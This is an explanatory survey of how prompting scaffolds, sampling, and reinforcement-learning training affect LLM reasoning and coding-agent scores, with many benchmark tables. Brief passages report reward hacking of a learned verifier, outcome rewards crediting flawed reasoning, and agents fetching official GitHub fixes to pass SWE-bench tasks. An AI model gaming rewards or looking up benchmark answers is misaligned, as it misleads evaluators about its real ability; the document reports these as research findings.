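Worked examples can also hurt ordinary models. In *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance* (2025), Medprompt with similar examples cut GPT-4o's score on suggesting possible diagnoses from 71.1% to 56.0%. Similar examples did not consistently beat random ones. *Absurd World* (2026), a reasoning test that alters the rules of everyday situations, reports that examples lowered the accuracy of a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 from 100% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the rules. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is not a reasoning model, dropped from 89% to 67% on one set of rules.

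One reason is that a model tends to copy the style of the examples, even when its own style would work better. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on GSM8K with three small models from 2024, comparing human-written examples from the benchmark's training set with examples each model wrote for itself. The table gives the best score for each kind of example, averaged over ten runs.

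| Model | Problem alone | "Let's think step by step" | Human-written examples | Model-written examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, general | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% | 84.4% |
| Mathstral-7B, trained for mathematics | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general but strong in mathematics | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% | 91.6% |

Human-written examples lowered Mathstral's score by almost ten points, but examples in its own style did not. This is consistent with the Medprompt result that GPT-4's explanations worked better than the experts'. Both kinds of examples helped Llama, because without them it sometimes answered before reasoning.

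Formatting also lowered scores. Given one human-written example, Qwen solved most of the problems but did not copy the dataset's answer format. It scored 3.0% when a program looked for answers in that format, and 86.9% when the researchers instead prompted it to state its final answer.

Developers often include human-written examples in the prompt when they measure a model's unaided score, so these scores can be weak baselines for judging how much a scaffold helps. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) also found that traditional examples were largely ineffective for recent open models.

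Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*. They tested small models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs and two other open reasoning models, and found that examples or an instruction to reason helped in 72% of cases. Five examples raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME from 10.0% to 43.3%.

The low starting score makes this evidence weak. Without examples, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 36.7% on the same exam, and it is strange for a model four times as large to do so much worse. The larger model also averaged 414 expressions of doubt, such as "wait", per problem, which the examples reduced to fewer than three. It was probably getting stuck in loops, and the examples may just have stopped them. For the 8-billion-parameter model, examples lowered the AIME score to 23.3% and the instruction lowered it to 3.3%. Examples can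 help a malfunctioning model, but the study gives little reason to expect the same gains from one that works properly.

### Asking for step-by-step reasoning

Instructions to reason helped more on some tasks than on others, and could also lower accuracy. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, reviewed more than 100 papers, tested 14 models on 20 datasets, and found large gains mainly in mathematics and logic. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested inferences from general statements that have exceptions, such as "birds fly". Prompting for a chain of thought lowered accuracy by an average of 11 points among models that already scored above 75%, though the effect varied widely between models.

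Instructions to reason improve mathematics scores less once a model reasons without being asked. In Pushkin and colleagues' experiment, the instruction added 14 points for Llama but only 2.3 for each of the other two models.

In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, Khan (2025) studied the same question in models from GPT-4o to GPT-5, again on GSM8K. Khan compared the problem alone, a simple request to think step by step, and an elaborate prompt that called the model a "pure mathematical reasoning engine", told it not to use outside common sense and required it to show every calculation.

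| Model | Problem alone | Simple request | Elaborate prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 100 problems | 88% | 93% | 97% |
| GPT-5, 1,317 problems | 94.0% | 96.4% | 94.0% |

The ban on common sense seemed to keep GPT-4o from making unwarranted assumptions, but it caused GPT-5 to make mistakes. In one problem, a lemonade stand charges $2 a cup on Monday and "the same price" on Tuesday. Given the elaborate prompt, GPT-5 replied that the total was impossible to determine because "the same price" might refer to the day's takings instead of the price of a cup.

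With GPT-5, the elaborate prompt did worse than the simple request but as well as the problem alone. The evidence for a reversal is also weak. The elaborate prompt led by four problems on GPT-4o, Khan ran each problem once, and the supposed GPT-5 model's label is dated ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5.

The simple request still removed 39% of that model's errors, which is surprising if reasoning models don't need to be told to reason. Part of the gain may have come from also asking the model to state its final answer clearly. Without a clear answer, Khan's program often had to take the last number in the response as the answer. A fairer test would ask for a clear answer in every prompt and change only the instruction to reason.

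Medprompt added 8.5 points to GPT-4's score. The contents of the prompt accounted for 6.7 of them, mostly through examples that got GPT-4 to reason well. o1-preview didn't need that help, and the examples lowered its score on MedQA. Medprompt's voting step added the other 1.8 points by removing 16% of GPT-4's remaining errors. A vote over five runs removed 14% of o1-preview's errors, so reasoning training had barely reduced the value of voting.

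## How training moves a scaffold's work into the model

o1-preview reasoned well without the worked examples that Medprompt had to supply to GPT-4. Developers have three main ways of training a model to do such work itself. They can fine-tune it on its own successful solutions, train it on complete searches with their dead ends, or reward right answers and let the model find its own way to them.

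### Fine-tuning on the model's own solutions

*STaR* (2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner, introduced a loop that needs questions with known answers but no worked solutions. Each round has four steps:

1. A prompt with a few worked examples gets the model to write out its reasoning and an answer to every question.
2. A program discards the solutions that end in a wrong answer.
3. For the questions the model got wrong, another prompt supplies the right answer and asks for reasoning that leads to it.
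4. The developer fine-tunes the model on both sets of solutions and starts again with the improved model.

Fine-tuning makes the correct solutions more likely by minimizing the average of −log p(r, a | x) over them, where, in the notation of *Generative Reward Models* (2024), x is the question, r the reasoning and a the answer. Sampling solutions and keeping only the correct ones amounts to reranking with a perfect verifier, but the program needs the answer key only during training, and afterwards the model works without the program or the key.

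The loop can't start unless the model already solves some of the problems. GPT-2, a much weaker predecessor of GPT-3, couldn't start it even on arithmetic. On yes-or-no questions, bad reasoning often passes the filter because it reaches the right answer by chance. Both problems also affect reinforcement learning.

Later versions changed the filter or the scale. The PaLM experiment with majority votes used the model's most common answer in place of the answer key. DeepSeek used a filter like STaR's midway through R1's training. It sampled several solutions per question from a partly trained model and kept only the correct, readable ones, which left about 600,000 reasoning examples for fine-tuning.

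### Training on complete searches

A model trained only on successful solutions gets little practice at recovering from mistakes. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a model on whole searches for solutions to Countdown problems, a generalized version of the Game of 24.

Suppose the numbers are 2, 6 and 9 and the target is 21. A text that shows only the best path would contain 6 × 2 = 12 and 12 + 9 = 21. A written-out search might begin with 9 − 6 = 3, which leaves 2 and 3. Those can't make 21, so the search would return to the original numbers and try 6 × 2.

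Gandhi and colleagues trained a language model from scratch on texts produced by ordinary search programs. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that there were 500,000 of these texts and that only 57% reached a correct solution. The model's search accuracy was still 25% higher than that of models trained only on the best paths.

This is the most direct form of absorption, since the model learns to write down what a search program did. Algorithm of Thoughts got similar behaviour from GPT-4 with five examples in a prompt, but GPT-4 already knew a great deal. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) explains that exhaustive searches can exceed the amount of text a model can handle, so Stream of Search used shortcuts that made the searches shorter but less successful. The method also needs a program that can already search for solutions,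 which is easy to write for Countdown but not for most mathematics.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

Outcome-based reinforcement learning needs only a way to check the final result. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a training run of this kind that started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had learned only to predict text. DeepSeek prompted the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another, with no advice on how to reason.

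At each training step, the model wrote 16 outputs for each of 32 questions. A program rewarded correct answers and proper use of the markers, with equal weight. It checked mathematics against a reference answer and code against test cases. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

R1's training questions included arithmetic puzzles such as the Game of 24, so its high score on that game in Zeng and colleagues' comparison is partly due to training on the same task.

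The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each output with the others for the same question. It calculates an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose all 16 outputs use the markers properly and four have the right answer. The rewards for the answer alone have a mean of 4/16 = 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the right outputs more likely and those in the wrong outputs less likely.

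| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

Training strongly reinforces correct answers when they are rare. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, the rewards contain no information about what to change.

GRPO also limits how far the model can move. If ρ is an output's new probability divided by its old one, and A is its advantage, the algorithm maximizes the average of

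min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A) − βD

The clip function keeps ρ within a set range, which removes the incentive for very large changes. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, which DeepSeek updated every 400 steps, and β sets the size of the penalty. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second model to predict the final reward from a partial solution. That prediction is difficult when later steps may reverse earlier ones, and the second model takes a lot of compute, so GRPO uses the group's average instead.

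The run lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million outputs. DeepSeek estimates that it would cost $202,000 at rental prices. A scaffold that samples and checks solutions has to repeat the process for every new question, whereas DeepSeek did most of this work once, in advance.

### What changed during training

R1-Zero's single-run score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. On MATH, it soon reached 90% or more on the easier problems, while its accuracy on the hardest ones rose more slowly, from about 55% to 90%.

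R1-Zero's outputs grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although DeepSeek did not reward length. One explanation is that a reward for right answers also favours length if longer solutions are right more often (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*). At training step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum output to 65,536 tokens, and both the score and the average length jumped.

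Reflection became more common too. DeepSeek counted ten words that often accompany it, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found five to seven times as many by the end of training. In one example, an intermediate version of the model was partway through an equation with nested square roots when it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait." and went back to the beginning.

These counts are only a rough measure of reflection. Longer outputs contain more of most words, so reflection didn't necessarily take up a larger share of the text. The word "wait" was almost absent early on and became much more frequent after step 8,000, close to when DeepSeek raised the length limit, which may have contributed to the increase.

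### Why DeepSeek avoided neural rewards and tree search

DeepSeek was concerned that a model would exploit a learned verifier's mistakes, and it also wanted to avoid the extra computation and complexity of retraining the verifier. It had seen such exploitation in an experiment with a learned reward for helpfulness, where the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell. It used learned rewards for R1's general behaviour, but only in the last 400 steps.

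DeepSeek found further problems with verifiers that score each step. It was hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. These verifiers were good at reranking finished solutions, but in DeepSeek's experiments they did not help reinforcement learning enough to justify the extra computation.

DeepSeek also tried to train a model with Monte Carlo tree search. The model divided its answers into parts, and a second model estimated the value of each partial answer to guide the search. DeepSeek then trained both models on the solutions the search found, and repeated the process. But text has far more possible continuations than a board game has moves. Limiting the number of continuations could leave the search stuck among poor answers, and training a good value model was difficult.

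Tree search could still improve answers when a program ran it at test time with a value model trained beforehand, but using it to improve the model over repeated rounds failed. DeepSeek's model learned to try alternatives without a search program to imitate, though DeepSeek does not conclude that verifiers and tree search can't work.

### What OpenAI has disclosed about o1

Much less is known about o1. In its September 2024 announcement, OpenAI said that a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm had taught o1 to use its chain of thought productively. OpenAI called the process highly data-efficient but gave no numbers. It said o1 had learned to correct mistakes, break down hard steps and change its approach. It also reported that o1's AIME accuracy rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think.

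The announcement does not name the algorithm or the training problems, or explain how OpenAI calculated the rewards. OpenAI used a learned scoring function to rerank o1's answers, but did not say whether it used one in training. R1-Zero shows that a simple method can produce a model of this kind, though OpenAI may have used a different one.

### Whether training adds new abilities

Reinforcement learning trains a model on solutions that the model itself produces, so it might only make the model better at finding solutions it could already find occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models up to 1,024 attempts per problem before and after training. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of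 attempts, in mathematics, programming and problems with images.

The clearest figures come from a run with Qwen2.5-7B on competition problems from a set called Omni-MATH:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
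| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the new problems, a scaffold with 256 samples and a perfect verifier would have raised the original model's single-run score by 58.9 points, and training raised it by 18.1, so the transfer fraction is 0.31. Training thus made the model more likely to solve on its first try some problems it could already solve with many tries, but slightly reduced the range of problems it could solve at all. Yue and colleagues tried six reinforcement learning algorithms, and with each, the trained model's pass@1 on these problems stayed more than 40 points below the original model's pass@256.

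Even if training does only this, it could be enough to match a voting or reranking scaffold, which also returns only answers that the model can already produce. It may not be enough to match a tree search, which solved many Game of 24 puzzles that GPT-4 missed in 100 ordinary attempts.

Yue and colleagues also compared which problems the models solved. On the 2024 AIME, the original Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of 30 problems with repeated sampling. The trained version solved 19, all of which were among the 23. On about 50 programming problems, another trained model solved one that its original version had missed and missed four that the original had solved.

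The run in the table produced about 460,000 outputs, less than a tenth as many as R1-Zero's run did. Longer training might give a different result, and two studies summarized by Wen and colleagues support this possibility. Mingjie Liu and colleagues found new patterns of reasoning after prolonged training, although they too saw some loss in pass@k. They suggested that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered too few kinds of problem. Yang Chen and colleagues reported that training improved pass@k even at 1,024 samples, especially on recent programming problems. The programming result matters because a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

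### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Guessing is a bigger problem on AIME. Each question has 1,000 possible answers, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Wen and colleagues therefore counted a sample as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning were right. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning.

The original model caught up under the ordinary measure as the number of samples grew, but under the stricter measure the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, even with 1,024 samples. The gap was larger on the 2025 exam, which took place after the original model's training data ended. The two models differed little on easier mathematics tests, whose problems the original model could solve within a few attempts, and the trained model did no better on a test with many physics problems.

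An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged the solutions, checking each one several times. Wen and colleagues confirmed some of its judgments by hand, but the model could still have missed mistakes or favoured solutions that resembled its own.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and removed 12 AIME problems that looked easy to guess, but the pattern remained. They also read the original model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. At least one solution was sound in five of the six clear cases, compared with four of six for the trained model. This is reassuring, but the sample is very small.

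One of the solutions they print as correct supports Wen and colleagues' concern. The problem is to find how many of a town's 900 residents own each of four items. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B gets a negative number, notices that this is impossible and starts again. On its third attempt it reaches the right answer, 73, despite two mistakes that cancel out. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later uses 805 instead of 905. The method is sound, but a strict grader would reject the solution. Their other printed example has no such errors.

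Wen and colleagues also argue that a reward for right answers indirectly rewards sound reasoning. Let p be the share of solutions with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, and β the chance that unsound reasoning does. In a large group with a reward standard deviation of σ, the average advantages are

sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

unsound reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

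If α is greater than β, training favours sound reasoning on average. With invented values of p = 0.3, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the average advantage is about 1.00 for sound reasoning and −0.43 for unsound reasoning. However, an unsound solution that reaches the right answer gets as much credit as a sound one. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training, the model eventually got nearly all the easy training questions right, but a substantial fraction of those answers still came with flawed reasoning.

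*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) examined this weakness with two other measures: how much a model's answer changed when the researchers cut its reasoning short, and whether a second model could work out the answer from the reasoning. On some tasks both measures were low after training, and training the model without any reasoning raised accuracy about as much. A higher score after reinforcement learning therefore doesn't prove that the written reasoning produced the improvement.

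### Getting past problems the model never solves

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found much the same limit as Yue and colleagues. They tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and 500 MATH problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points.

The researchers point to the case in the GRPO table where every answer is wrong. All the advantages are then zero, so the model learns nothing from the problems it most needs to learn from. To get around this, they sampled each training problem 256 times and picked ten that the model rarely solved and ten that were slightly too hard for it. A teacher model wrote solutions to these 20 problems, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the solutions before continuing with reinforcement learning. After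 three rounds, pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than at the start.

So training can expand what a model can solve, but in this experiment it needed outside help. Other results suggest that learning from a stronger model improves a model in ways that reinforcement learning alone often doesn't. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs beat its original version at both small and large k. DeepSeek compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-32B, which scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and 72.6% after fine-tuning on R1's outputs instead.

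These experiments used much smaller models than R1-Zero. DeepSeek reports that its early attempts with small models failed to improve AIME scores, and that large gains came only with larger models. The limits that Yue and Cai found may therefore be less severe for the largest models.

### Where the reflection came from

Reflection can appear in models before reinforcement learning, although DeepSeek presents it as emerging from that training without instruction. The Qwen model in the example about the town had not had this training, but it noticed an impossible result and started again. Yue and colleagues cite several other studies that found reflective behaviour in models before reinforcement learning.

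DeepSeek also acknowledges that V3-Base, the model R1-Zero started from, was trained on some web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek had not added any deliberately. It says the training data included a significant volume of reasoning traces too. Reinforcement learning may have strengthened habits that the model had already learned from text written by other models or by people.

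But V3-Base probably did not copy them from o1. Its training data ended in July 2024, two months before o1 came out, and OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning. DeepSeek also repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released a month before o1. After about 10,000 updates, that model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME and 18.1% on the 2025 exam, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the version with ordinary fine-tuning.

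The method can therefore improve a model that has never seen a reasoning model's output. But Qwen2-Math could still have learned from solutions written by ordinary models, and DeepSeek reports only its scores, not how often it reflected before and after training. The evidence supports a narrower claim than DeepSeek's. Nobody told R1-Zero when to reflect, but reinforcement learning probably made an existing habit of reflecting more frequent and more useful rather than creating it.

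## What training has not absorbed

Reinforcement learning made models reason far better in a single run, but voting still removed about a third of o1's errors on the AIME, and the best systems in programming contests still sample many programs. Perhaps developers haven't trained models hard enough to do without scaffolds. Gai and colleagues propose a deeper reason, which is that a program that calls a model many times can carry out computations that a similar model can't do in a single run unless that run is long enough.

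### Finding a path

Their mathematical example amounts to asking whether a driver can get from town s to town t on a map of one-way roads. In the scaffold, the model only answers questions such as whether a road leads from town u to town v, which it can look up on the map. The program keeps a list of the towns it has reached. For each new town on the list, it asks the model about roads to every town not yet listed and adds the ones it can reach. When there are no new towns to add, the answer is yes if t is on the list. For a map of 100 towns, this takes at most 100² = 10,000 questions and a few hundred bits of memory.

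An unaided model has to work out the answer from the whole map. Language models produce each token by passing text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer does many computations in parallel, but the number of sequential steps does not grow with the map. Complexity theorists call the class of problems that such shallow circuits can solve TC⁰.

Path-finding belongs to a different set, NL, which contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with very little memory if it always guesses right. On a map, it only has to remember the current town and guess the next road. Path-finding is one of the hardest problems in NL, because a shallow circuit for it would yield shallow circuits for all the others. Most complexity theorists believe that no such circuit exists, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no model with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable size can answer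 correctly for every map, however it is trained.

A short chain of thought doesn't change this. Suppose the chain grows with the logarithm of the input's length, so a model writes 10 tokens for an input of 1,000 symbols and 20 for a million. If each token can be one of two symbols, there are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible chains for the smaller input, and a circuit could check them all in parallel with only two more layers. A chain as long as that input would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities, which is too many for this argument to work.

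The theorem implies only that a model with a short chain must fail on some maps. It might still do well on most maps, and a large enough model could handle every map up to a given size.

### Students of a scaffold

Gai and colleagues also tested how much of a scaffold's gain a model can acquire through training. They trained student models on a scaffold's full transcripts, then had each student write such a transcript by itself in one run.

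The simplest tests used models with 0.68 million parameters. One task was Sokoban on a 5 × 5 grid, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box onto a target. A search program that used the model to pick the two most promising moves at each position solved 99% of ordinary puzzles and 98% of a set with longer solutions. A student model of the same size, fine-tuned on the program's transcripts, did about as well as the original model did without the program, and using twenty times as many transcripts barely improved its results.

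Larger students did better, but on this task they only narrowed the gap from 65 points to 13. With a different scaffold, which backtracked when a verifier's score fell, the largest students outperformed their teacher.

The most realistic test used Qwen3-1.7B, a small general model, on competition mathematics. In the tree-shaped scaffold, the model writes several independent solutions, reads them in groups, and writes a new solution from each group, repeating the grouping until one solution is left. The largest tree started with 64 solutions and needed 85 calls to the model (64 + 16 + 4 + 1).

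The model scored about 31% alone and 43.6% with 85 calls, while the students levelled off near 36%. The transfer fraction is therefore about (36 − 31) / (43.6 − 31) = 0.4. Students recovered most of the gain from small trees but collapsed when trained on trees with three rounds of merging. Training more of the model's parameters added only 2.2 points.

A student model with 4 billion parameters beat the scaffold, but that doesn't show that it absorbed the procedure, because a model more than twice as large is better at mathematics to begin with.

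Longer chains of thought closed the gap on a separate task, working out arithmetic expressions with 20 operations. The scaffold sampled 16 candidates for each step and kept one that matched the correct calculation. Models that had learned to write just the first few steps did far worse alone than with the scaffold, and only those that wrote 19 or 20 steps matched it. Most of the improvement came between 18 and 19 steps.

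### What this means for reasoning models

The theorem doesn't limit reasoning models as they are normally used. DeepSeek-R1's chains run to thousands of tokens, while the logarithm of a problem's length is only about 10 for a problem of 1,000 tokens. Gai and colleagues also cite a proof by Mirtaheri and colleagues that, under another standard assumption, one long chain can solve a path-finding task that a vote over many short chains can't.

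The experiments don't settle the matter either, because Qwen3-1.7B had its reasoning mode switched off and the students learned by imitating transcripts, without reinforcement learning. The results apply better to the ordinary models of 2022 and 2023. Those models wrote short answers, so a scaffold could supply reasoning steps that didn't fit in them.

For reasoning models, the more practical obstacle is the length of the transcript. QED-Nano is a 4-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning to write olympiad proofs. Its scaffold keeps a pool of proofs, repeatedly merges random groups of them into new ones, and picks a winner by comparing pairs. This raised the model's score on a set of olympiad problems from 40.0% to 56.9%, closing 28% of the gap to a perfect score, but used about 22 times as many tokens. One full transcript runs to about 1.5 million tokens, while the model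 can take in only 262,000 at once. The scaffold works within this limit by splitting the work across many calls, so no single call has to contain the whole transcript.

Gai and colleagues tried QED-Nano with smaller trees, whose transcripts would be easier to train on. No tree with five to seven calls gave a clear gain. Only a tree with 40 calls did, and its transcript was again far too long.

### Parallel sampling by the developers

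Several companies sell modes that work on a problem in parallel, such as xAI's Grok 4 Heavy, Google's Gemini Deep Think and OpenAI's "pro" models. The clearest measurements come from launches where a developer reported results for the same model with and without parallel sampling.

Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored 84.8% on the science test GPQA when a learned scoring model chose among the equivalent of 256 samples. Each sample could use up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning. According to *Budget for Reasoning to the Token*, xAI's Grok 3 scored 84.6% with a vote over 64 samples, and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 79.7% at high effort. Anthropic did not offer this parallel method to users of Claude 3.7.

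Anthropic used a similar procedure on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that an agent has to fix in existing code. According to R&D World, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 it sampled several patches, discarded those that broke visible tests and used a scoring model to choose among the rest. Even a single attempt is an agent run with tools, so the table compares one attempt with many, not a model without a scaffold with one that has it.

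| Model | Test | One attempt | In parallel | Errors removed | First match with one attempt | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | AIME 2024 | 61.3 | 80.0 | 48% | o3-mini, already out | none |
| Grok 3, February 2025 | AIME 2024 | 83.9 | 93.3 | 58% | o4-mini, April 2025 (probably) | 2 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | 62.3 | 70.3 | 21% | Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | 3 months |
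| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | 72.5 | 79.4 | 25% | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 (probably) | 6 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | 72.7 | 80.2 | 27% | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 (about a tie) | 6 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | 77.2 | 82 | 21% | Claude Opus 5.5, by October 2026 | at most 13 months |

The AIME scores come from R&D World, the single score for Claude 3.7 on SWE-bench from Future AGI, and the scores for the two Claude 4 models from Beebom's *Anthropic’s Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 Set a New Benchmark*. Beebom also lists OpenAI's codex-1 at 72.1%, so codex-1 may have matched Claude 3.7 slightly before Claude Sonnet 4 did.

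The November 2025 match is an estimate. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal public scaffold. It finds that developers' own scores for Claude and Gemini models are two to four points higher, which would put Opus 4.5 at about 79% to 81%.

Single attempts thus caught up within months, but parallel sampling kept helping each new model. It removed between 21% and 27% of the errors on SWE-bench Verified, with no clear decline from one Claude model to the next. Sonnet 4's gain over Claude 3.7 was 1.3 times what sampling had added to Claude 3.7, a transfer fraction of 1.3. The fraction for Sonnet 4.5's gain over Sonnet 4 was only 0.6. Neither figure is evidence that training absorbed the gains from sampling, since the new models also had other improvements.

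OpenAI's results on ARC-AGI-1 are consistent with this. GPT-5.2 Pro made about 31% fewer errors than GPT-5.2, possibly because it works in parallel.

The 77.2% baseline for Sonnet 4.5, an average over ten trials, is stronger than a plain attempt because the prompt already included part of what a scaffold might do. In it, Anthropic instructed the model to use tools more than 100 times if possible and to write its own tests first.

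### Doubts about SWE-bench Verified

These lags depend on a benchmark that has lost much of its credibility. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI said in February 2026 that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. If newer models had seen more of the problems, their single scores are too high and the lags in the table are too short.

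Agents can also find the answers online. In early runs for *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), DeepSeek and Qwen models with web access fetched the official fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the agents' internet access.

A patch can also pass the tests without being good enough to merge. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked software maintainers whether they would merge patches written by AI. The maintainers accepted only 68% of human-written patches that projects had already merged. After adjusting for this, METR (2026) reports that their acceptance rate for AI patches was about 24 percentage points below the automated score. A scaffold that picks patches by running tests may therefore improve the score more than it improves the code.

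### Agent scaffolds in 2026

An agent scaffold, which many developers call a harness, gives a model its instructions and tools and controls how much of the earlier work stays in the prompt. Studies published in 2026 seem to reach different conclusions about how much the scaffold matters, partly because they measure different things.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed 18 models on a public leaderboard that runs them with more than one scaffold. In the most extreme cases, changing the scaffold cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100. They compare this with two years of falling prices, at a rate of roughly tenfold a year. After accounting for the benchmark and the price, scaffolds also explained more of the variation in scores than models did.

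Two scaffolds can differ greatly in cost but only slightly in accuracy. Suppose a model scores 60% for $1, 62% for $10 and 64% for $100 with scaffold A, but 64% for $1 with scaffold B. Scaffold B reaches 64% at a hundredth of the cost, but at $1 it is only four points more accurate.

The choice of baseline also matters. Nearly all of Gundlach and colleagues' comparisons start from the same general-purpose scaffold, which requires the model to write Python code for every action. They note that another baseline would give different results, and that scaffolds built for one benchmark may not work as well on others. Liu and Han cite a starker case, in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one, a difference that came mostly from the connection.

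Starace's 28-point difference on GAIA, the test of assistant tasks, was also measured against a weak baseline. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with a simple loop and 84% with a scaffold that divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. The simple loop had a different web tool and no text editor. The models' reasoning modes were also off, which probably made a separate planner more helpful. On the easier tasks, the gap for Opus was three points.

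Liu and Han's results suggest that reasoning can replace some of this structure. Turning off reasoning lowered a small Qwen model's score by 11 points with mini-SWE-agent, which has only one tool, but did not lower it with two more elaborate scaffolds. The drop is about five tasks out of 45, so chance could explain much of it.

A scaffold matters more when the model is short of something it needs, such as context. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited a model to 20,480 tokens of context, a small fraction of what current models accept. A scaffold that shortened old tool results and stepped in when the agent got stuck raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. Three other models also improved with the same scaffold, without further tuning.

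### How much is noise

Liu and Han point out that most earlier comparisons ran each combination of model and scaffold only once. They tested seven models with Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and repeated many runs without changing anything. On the 45 hardest tasks, these repeats gave a different result 13% of the time. Switching to another scaffold also changed the result 13% of the time, and switching to another model changed it 26% of the time.

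No scaffold led consistently. On 445 easier tasks, the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent was 0.2 points, although Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, to mini-SWE-agent's 800. Costs varied more than scores did. For one model, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest without clearly solving more tasks.

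Some combinations of model and scaffold did show real effects, in opposite directions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other scaffolds by eight to nine points, apparently because it does not continue a response that the length limit cuts off. Of the 34 attempts where this happened, 33 failed. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks. Averaging over models hides both effects. Failures can also depend on the scaffold rather than the model. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three scaffolds and found that each scaffold had the same typical failures with both models.

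### Strong models in a plain scaffold

The strongest models seem to need a tailored scaffold least. The software company Ramp compared coding models in their developers' own scaffolds and in a generic one. The blogger micjm (2026), in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, set the results beside an index of general ability. These are the largest and smallest losses:

| Model | Ability index | Own scaffold | Generic scaffold | Change in points |
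|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
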